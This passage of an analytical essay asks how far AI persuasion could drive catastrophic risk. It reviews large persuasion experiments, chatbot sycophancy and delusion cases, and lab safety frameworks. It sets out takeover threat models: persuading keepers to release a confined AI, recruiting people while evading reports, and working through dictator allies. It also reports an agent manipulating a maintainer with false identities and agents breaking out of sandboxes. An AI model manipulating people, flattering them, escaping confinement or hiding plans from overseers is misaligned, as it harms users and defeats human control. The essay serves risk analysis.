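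It could instead build a model of the guard from his emails, phone records and past decisions. This would be a predictive model like Centaur, the system trained on ten million choices, rather than an emulation, because many different brains could have produced the same emails. It would probably work best when the guard was doing something he had often done before.

For unfamiliar situations, it could add a humanlike component, as Bostrom's argument suggests. A scan of one donor's brain would be enough, so it wouldn't need to scan the guard's. But an emulation of the donor couldn't reveal whether this guard was in debt, disliked his manager or had already heard about a new kind of fraud from a friend.

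## Whether persuasion keeps rising with capability

A manipulator who can't find out whether a guard is in debt can still argue with him. Researchers have measured the effects of argument in very large experiments, and the three views imply different results. On the capability view, AI systems should become more persuasive as they become more capable and eventually far surpass the best humans. On the similarity view, their poor understanding of the listener should limit their persuasiveness. On the limits view, they should stop improving soon after they match the best humans, because there are few better ways to persuade left to find.

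### AI against expert persuaders

AI systems can already change people's opinions by text better than expert humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, without knowing which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers measured a persuader's effect as the difference, in percentage points, between its listeners' final ratings and the control group's.

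The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

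| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's margin over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, the best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

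In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the human persuaders did. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the human persuaders, so much of the difference came from larger gifts. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Clark in *Import AI 462*, reported a difference of 10.8 pence, so the exact size of the AI's advantage is less certain than its direction.

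### More facts or better insight?

The AI systems may have won mainly because they write faster. They averaged 294 words per reply and began within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have said. The debaters' effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The researchers also limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it tied with the coached debaters.

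The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. After adjustment for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but lowered their ratings of how well it understood them by only about 7.

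This suggests that a persuader can make up for a poor model of the listener by saying more. Suppose each claim has a 3% chance of changing the listener's mind, and the persuader can't tell which one will. Twelve claims give a 31% chance of success (1 − 0.97¹²), and 37 claims give a 68% chance. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention this kind of trial and error within a single conversation as one possible explanation, but their data fit two others equally well. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or a long list of claims may make a case look strong.

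*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports earlier experiments that directly tested how much it helps to know the listener. They covered 19 language models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the listener, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, gender and politics, increased the persuasive effect by only 0.4 points on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence increased it by 2.3 points, compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Expressing the argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than that simple instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which relies on getting people to talk about their own experiences. Both of these methods depend more on understanding the listener.

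Understanding the listener may still help, since even a model with no background information could read the listener's replies and adapt to them. In the same experiments, a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a fixed 200-word message did, though a conversation also contains more words. The slowed AI did as well as the coached debaters with about the same number of words. The debaters are human and had practised for hours, so any advantage from sharing the listener's architecture was too small to show. This counts against the similarity view, at least for machines that have learned from human writing.

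The evidence that facts drive the persuasion is also weaker than the 89% figure suggests. Slowing the AI changed its speed, message length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction to use facts on seven models, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The instruction didn't make the models more persuasive overall. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but almost halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 points. Another AI model rated the conversations for ten strategies, and the use of sources and numbers had no clear relation to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting an action, such as calling a politician, had the strongest relation, though a persuader may suggest actions more often to people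 who already seem convinced.

Listeners in these experiments were bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. In the 2025 experiments, about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. But telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a source of persuasiveness. That may not hold outside politics, because an attacker who claims to be the guard's manager needs the guard to believe one particular lie.

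### Bigger models and better training

In 2024, AI persuasion looked as though it might already be close to its limit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 short messages by 24 language models on 25,982 people in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024). The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Bigger models seemed to do better only because they more reliably wrote coherent, on-topic messages, and a model that already does this reliably can't gain much by improving at it.

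Those were single messages, and persuasion had more room to improve in conversation. The 2025 experiments measured how much size, later training, instructions and personal information each contributed. Developers do later training after a model has learned from a huge body of text, to make it behave in particular ways.

| Change to the AI | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
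| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

If the first row is right, increasing size alone makes models more persuasive only slowly. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so adding 10 points would take about 6.3 such increases, or roughly two million times as much computing power. Even this trend appeared reliably only when the researchers gave all the models the same later training. Among models as released by companies, the newer version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

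Choosing replies by predicted effect matters most to the capability view, because it means testing messages on a model of a person before sending one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the researchers sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, at least matching the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because the replies each of them wrote were too similar for the choice to matter much. The predictive model made persuasion a few points more effective, but didn't bring it close to control.

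These results count against the idea that persuasiveness simply comes with greater general ability. They fit the view that it is a skill developers can train, and a highly capable AI could presumably train it too. The researchers estimated that the best combination of everything they tried would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

It is harder to tell whether newer models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, because the models they tested beat campaign advertisements. An earlier study by much the same group found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. On an immigration question, conversations with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. But the advertisement lasted at most a minute, while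 the conversations typically ran to seven turns. When the same researchers tested a newer set of models a few months later, the figures were mostly lower. Grok 4 was tested both times and also did worse in the second experiment, in which the AI always argued against the participant's own view, so the lower figures don't mean that newer models are less persuasive.

If the advantage comes from the number of claims, reading speed limits it. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 experiments wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 replies of 294 words), which takes about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with a gain of about 4 points. Another tripling might add 4 more, but it would take 24 minutes to read, and few people would read for that long unpaid.

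A more capable AI might get past this limit by choosing better claims instead of making more of them, but the tie with the coached debaters doesn't show whether it could. Perhaps nobody can do much better with 50 words every minute and a half, or perhaps the models of early 2026 were only as good as the best humans at choosing what to say. Researchers could test this by holding each new generation of models to human speed and length. On the limits view, the models should keep tying with the debaters, while on the capability view they should pull ahead.

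### What remains after ten months

Most of the effect of a single conversation disappears. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. A median of 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The AI systems were still 1.5 points ahead. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

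The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and nearly a third of the people from the first three experiments didn't take part. But people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, so dropouts probably don't explain the difference.

The decay seems to be fast at first and then slower. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If an effect fell to 40% of its previous size every month, practically nothing would be left after ten months (0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001), but about 14% was left in the 2026 experiments. This comparison is rough because the models and the people were different. A few people may have changed their minds for good while most gradually returned to their earlier views.

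How much the decay matters depends on how long the manipulator needs the persuasion to last. If a guard only has to open a door tonight, it doesn't matter whether he is still persuaded in ten months. But getting an employee to keep a secret for a year would take repeated conversations, and the experiments don't show whether their effects would add up or weaken as the employee got used to them.

### From a £1 gift to an open door

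AI models that are better at changing opinions may not be better at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. The models raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

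The eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they got, which makes the lack of a correlation less surprising. The researchers also found, more usefully for thinking about manipulation, that the AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause but got signatures mainly from people who already had. So it was good at getting sympathetic people to do something they hadn't got round to. A manipulator facing a guard who doesn't want to open the door needs an action, rather than a change of opinion, from someone who isn't sympathetic.

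Average shifts on a rating scale are also easy to misread. Suppose a guard's willingness to let a stranger in is 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and he would open the door only at 90. If an AI moved him by 13 points, he would reach 18. Even the 26.5 points estimated for the most persuasive AI would take him only to about 32, so he would still keep the door shut. Firmly held opinions may move less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. That is much less than the typical shift on policy questions, though the studies aren't directly comparable.

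The £1 bonus result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Giving the bonus away cost people money, but the money was a windfall, most people approve of the cause, and nobody risked a job or a prison sentence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with more money, in which people decided how to divide a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice had a detectable effect on what people did. However, the advisers weren't necessarily trying to push them in one direction, and with only about 150 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

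No ethical experiment can ask people to do something that would seriously harm them, so the evidence on this point may remain thin. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) goes further than most tests by covering decisions about public policy, finance and health in three countries, with real stakes. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work. But a real manipulator could also offer bribes, make threats or pretend to be the target's manager. Experiments in which an AI argues about the minimum wage provide little evidence of how well those methods would work.

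### People who talk to chatbots for months

Outside the laboratory, some people have come to believe very strange things during long conversations with chatbots, and some have acted on them. The press calls this "AI psychosis", though *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most of the known cases involve delusions rather than hallucinations or other signs of psychosis. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases. AI seems to have changed minds far more in these cases than in any experiment, so it matters how common they are and whether the chatbots caused the beliefs.

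The most commonly suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which sycophancy can lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. In a simplified example, a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that she has discovered a new law of physics. She asks a chatbot on five separate days, believing that it judges independently each time and is right 70% of the time. The chatbot always says yes, whether or not she is right. Each answer multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3, so they go from 4 to 1 against to about 17 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 95%. She updates correctly on each answer, and her only error is believing that the chatbot is an independent judge.

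The chatbot in this example has no target and needs no model of the woman. Training can produce such behaviour by trial and error, much as an online shop tests its emails, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

The best figures on how often this happens come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. In 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, the potential to distort beliefs was severe, as when Claude confirmed a delusion. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later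 regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

These rates are per conversation and can't be converted into rates per person. If severe cases fell at random, someone who had 500 conversations would have about a one in three chance of at least one. If a small group of users accounted for nearly all of them, almost everyone else's risk would be close to zero. The true rates could be higher, since people who come to regret something may never tell the chatbot. They could also be lower, because when events are rare, false positives can make up a large share of even an accurate classifier's findings. If it correctly flags 4 conversations in 10,000 as containing a distorted belief and wrongly flags another 4, half of its findings are false. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but a one-level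 difference matters for events this rare.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, had possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so hundreds of thousands of people with psychosis would probably use ChatGPT even if it had no effect on their health. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have become ill without it.

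Collections of individual cases have the same problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from users, relatives and others who answered a survey about harm from chatbots. Delusions were clearly present in 102 of them, and the most common was a belief that the AI was conscious. The chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in about half of these 102 cases. About a third of all the accounts mentioned earlier mental illness, but only 6% mentioned earlier psychosis. This suggests that chatbots also affect people with no history of psychosis, but people who answer such a survey already suspect the chatbot, and some accounts may have left out an earlier illness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations themselves, but from only 19 users. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, perhaps because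 it was unusually harmful or because many people used it.

Comparisons over time don't settle the question either. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but different kinds of users may also have started to leave feedback. Convincing evidence would need something closer to an experiment, such as giving randomly chosen users a less sycophantic version of the same model and following them for months.

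Even if chatbots cause many of these delusions, the cases are weaker evidence of control than they seem. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs most often grew when Claude endorsed what users already thought, and that users usually sought that endorsement and built on it. A chatbot that agrees with everything might convince a suspicious guard that his manager is spying on him, but it couldn't lead a guard who trusted his manager to that belief.

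Dependence may give an AI more control than persuasion does. In a small number of conversations, users called Claude "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions, and others repeatedly asked it what to write to a partner and seemed to send its words unchanged. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. An AI wouldn't have to out-argue a guard who relied on it this way, because it could just tell him to open the door when he asked whether he should.

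## How much of the premise the case for catastrophic risk needs

An AI that people already obey doesn't need to be persuasive. Other arguments for catastrophic risk assume that an AI would have to gain influence over people, and they differ a great deal in how much it would need. In one, developers have confined the AI, and it must persuade the people who guard it. In another, it recruits or pays large numbers of people. An AI might also gain power through technology, such as hacking or new weapons, and need hardly any social skill.

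### Winning over the keepers

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) lists confinement among the most promising ways to deal with a dangerous AI in the medium term. If the confinement has no technical flaws, the AI can get out only by persuading someone to release it. Its developers can pick gatekeepers who are hard to persuade and tell them what to expect. The case for catastrophic risk from an AI confined this way therefore requires that the AI can reliably influence people chosen to resist it. Yudkowsky's role-plays suggest that some gatekeepers would give in, but none of his participants had a real AI to contain.

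The rules for release determine how reliable the AI's influence must be. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of five keepers, independently of the others. If any one of them can release it, its chance of getting out is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If two particular keepers must both agree, its chance is 0.3², or 9%. The 83% is a high estimate because it assumes that a keeper who refuses won't tell the others what the AI tried.

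Some developers now confine their most capable models during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments with no live internet access. The company also tests the confinement by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Automated monitors watch for suspicious behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

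This makes persuasion harder, because the AI can't succeed just by leaving its overseers unsure. It would have to give several teams a convincing explanation in half an hour, and do so again after the next alert. But such confinement mostly applies before release. Once a model is available to the public, it no longer has to persuade any particular person.

### Recruiting many people

An AI in contact with the public can try one person after another. This seems to require only some influence over some people, the weakest version of the premise. If the AI has a 1% chance of recruiting each person it approaches, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

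1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

But a failed attempt can have consequences. Suppose each attempt also has a separate 5% chance of being reported, and one report is enough to stop the AI. Reports are then five times as common as successes, so a success comes before the first report only about one time in six:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 0.17.

On average, the AI would approach only about 17 people before it recruited someone or was reported, so it would almost never reach 300. Approaching more people wouldn't help, because its chance of success depends on the ratio of recruits to reports. If 5% of people still reported it, the AI could get that chance back up to 95% only if it could recruit everyone else, which would mean reliably influencing nearly anyone it approached. So when a single report would stop the AI, the argument from large numbers needs a much stronger version of the premise than it first appears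 to.

In practice a single report may achieve very little. The person who receives it may not believe it, or may not connect it with a similar report from another city. The table shows how the AI's chances improve if it can survive several reports.

| Reports needed to stop the AI | Chance of at least one success first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 17 | 95% |

The AI could also make requests that nobody would think to report. A laboratory technician asked to smuggle out a virus will probably call security, but a courier offered $50 to carry a parcel across town has no reason to. If the AI can divide its plan into ordinary jobs and pay for them, it needs no more influence than any other employer. But some plans have steps that look suspicious however they are divided, such as ordering the ingredients for a weapon. A plan may also need several willing accomplices. If each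 attempt to recruit someone has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of prompting a report that ends the plan, the chance of recruiting three people before the first such report is (1/6)³, or about 1 in 200, even if no recruit later backs out.

The attempts probably won't be independent either. People in the same company have had the same training, so a trick that fails on one of them is more likely to fail on the rest. Suppose a trick has a one in ten chance of working on 10% of people, and otherwise works on nobody. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts falls from 95% to about 10%. When the trick does work, it works on about 30 people instead of three. Similar targets make total failure more likely, but also make it more likely that many people fall for the same trick at once. An AI could reduce the risk of total failure by trying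 different tricks on different people.

People also warn each other. After the first report, a company might tell its whole staff about the fraud, which could reduce the AI's chance of deceiving each employee to 0.1% and raise the chance that each one reports it to 20%. The AI would then have about a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding before the next report. Three hundred strangers who find work through an app would be easier targets than 300 colleagues because they have no security department to warn them.

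In August 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, disclosed that an AI agent in one of its tests had used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused. One refusal is very weak evidence about how persuasive the agent was, since even an agent that persuaded 95% of people would fail one time in 20. Maintainers are also harder than most people to trick into accepting malicious code, because checking code is part of their job. The case does show that an AI may try to manipulate someone unasked, and that an ordinary check can stop it. The first point needs some care, because AISI says in its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

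### A small advantage in persuasion

Some people who worry about AI argue that a system only slightly better than the best human persuaders could still take control. They start from history:

1. A few people, such as Lenin and Napoleon, have gained control of countries, largely by getting others to follow them.
2. An AI that was slightly better at this than any human could work through human allies, who would hold the offices that an AI can't.
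3. It could support many allies at once and concentrate on those who did well.
4. An ally who ruled a country could order people to build the factories, weapons or computers that the AI needed.
5. So even a small advantage in persuasion could give an AI enough power to do without people's cooperation.

One objection is that such leaders were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and most people with similar ambitions never get one. Defenders of the argument reply that an AI could also wait for a crisis, and that supporting many people would make it less dependent on luck. Suppose one ambitious politician in 10,000 becomes a dictator. Supporting 300 of them would give the AI about a 3% chance that at least one succeeds. If its help made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, the chance would be about 26%. But both figures again depend on the politicians'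 chances being independent, and politicians in the same country compete for the same office.

Another objection is that people notice when something strange is happening and push back, whereas a software flaw can be exploited in every copy until someone fixes it. Even dictators have had to bargain with generals and party officials. They could still get enormous projects done, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb, but an ally who commanded an army might see no reason to keep obeying an AI. The AI would need to influence him for years, and in the experiments most of the effect of a conversation had faded after ten months. The AI would probably have to make itself useful to him, for example by running his surveillance of possible rivals.

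The advantage would also have to last. If every politician had an equally persuasive AI, the AIs might cancel out much of each other's influence. Success in politics also takes more than words. Some cult leaders controlled their followers partly through drugs, intimidation and isolation, which experiments with text messages don't test. An AI could use voices and video, or persuade a charismatic person to speak for it, but we don't know how much that would make up for the limits of text.

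Defenders sometimes suggest a shorter route, in which the AI persuades the head of the company that built it. In this scenario, he already wants to believe that the system is good, and other companies run software the AI has written. This would be an efficient way to gain power, but it changes the argument, because the AI now needs reliable influence over one particular person instead of a small advantage over many. If he refuses, there may be nobody else in the same position for the AI to persuade.

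I find the argument strongest as a claim about probability. A small advantage in manipulation, used on enough people for long enough, could make a takeover considerably more likely, especially if nobody was looking for it. That doesn't mean the advantage would be enough by itself to cause one.

### Gaining power by technical means

An AI good enough at engineering might not need to persuade anyone of anything important. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists technologies that some writers expect to give the first developer of superintelligence power over everyone else. These technologies include new biological weapons, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, swarms of drones and automated factories. The closest item to manipulation is technology that makes battlefield information untrustworthy. The paper associates mass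 manipulation mainly with the view that AI will take over much human work without causing extinction.

In these scenarios people still control the AI, so it doesn't need to manipulate its owners. An AI acting on its own would need electricity, computers and probably laboratories, and would have to deal with people to get them. But ordering supplies by email takes only ordinary social skill. The AI would also have to hide its plans from its developers, which may be easier than persuading them, because behaving normally is often enough.

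Hacking is the technical route with the most evidence behind it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a long way from taking over the world, but it suggests that an AI may find a flaw in its confinement before it can persuade someone to release it.

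Power could also pass to AI systems without an attack. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how people might let AI systems make more and more decisions because the systems make them well. The systems would become harder to replace over time, even if they stopped doing what people wanted. This could happen without any manipulation, though people would have to find the systems useful.

### How companies and official bodies treat manipulation

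Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and the current version is in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. This requires more than a small average effect on many people, but much less than the ability to control anyone. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It argues against very costly security measures for such models partly because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself.

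Google classes this threshold as a misuse risk, which means it covers people using a model to manipulate others. Google requires the safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model externally, so they wouldn't necessarily apply to an AI that manipulated Google's own staff. A separate threshold covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Persuading an overseer might count as evading oversight, although Google doesn't mention persuasion in the definition.

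The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. It covers manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it applies to both the argument from large numbers and the argument about chosen people. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, reported that in experiments AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human writing, but that manipulation with AI was not yet widespread in the real world. The report appeared in February, before the experiments in which AI systems beat champion debaters.

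OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk category with several levels. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the highest level, which a model would reach if it could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their interests. This is close to the strongest version of the premise, and an AI could win over a few of the people overseeing it long before it reached that level. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

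OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm. Zvi found this unconvincing. A critic quoted by Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the change was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of a chemical weapon. Researchers have now measured persuasion in thousands of people, so the difficulty of testing is a weaker reason. But those experiments measured opinions, small donations and signatures, so they don't show when persuasion becomes catastrophic.

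OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will address persuasion in other ways, including limits on political campaigning, investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. A revision in October 2026 made human agency one of five central values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the revision left these prohibitions unchanged.

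A rule about behaviour describes what a model should do, whereas a threshold depends on what the model could do if it broke the rules, and can require stronger safeguards before release. This difference matters because OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised document, as CNA also reports. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to develop its framework further, but the announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security and didn't mention persuasion.

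### If the similarity view or the limits view is right

None of the arguments for catastrophic risk considered here depends on the claim that a much more capable agent can control anyone through any channel. The similarity and limits views would still weaken some of these arguments more than others.

| Route to power | Influence it needs | If the similarity view is right | If the limits view is right |
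|---|---|---|---|
| Winning over keepers | Reliable influence over chosen people | Much harder until the AI learns to model people | Much harder, perhaps permanently |
| Recruiting many people | Some influence over some people, and few effective reports | Slightly harder, since trial and error can replace a model | Still possible, especially with payment |
| Technical means | Little or none | Almost unaffected | Unaffected, unless technical skill has a similar ceiling |

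How much this should change someone's estimate of the total risk depends on which routes they were worried about. Suppose they put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, made up of 2 percentage points for an AI that wins over its keepers, 3 for one that recruits many people and 5 for technical means. If the limits view ruled out the first route completely, the total would fall to 8%. It would fall by less if an AI that couldn't persuade its keepers looked for a flaw in its sandbox instead.

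On either view, people might also get more warning, since an AI's failed attempts at persuasion would have witnesses. Developers could learn from those failures if people reported them and someone connected the reports. But an AI that knew its own limits might not try to persuade anyone until it had a better chance.

The similarity view is also less reassuring than it looks because people would understand an alien AI badly too. They might not recognise that it was preparing a cyberattack, and it wouldn't need to understand them very well to carry one out.
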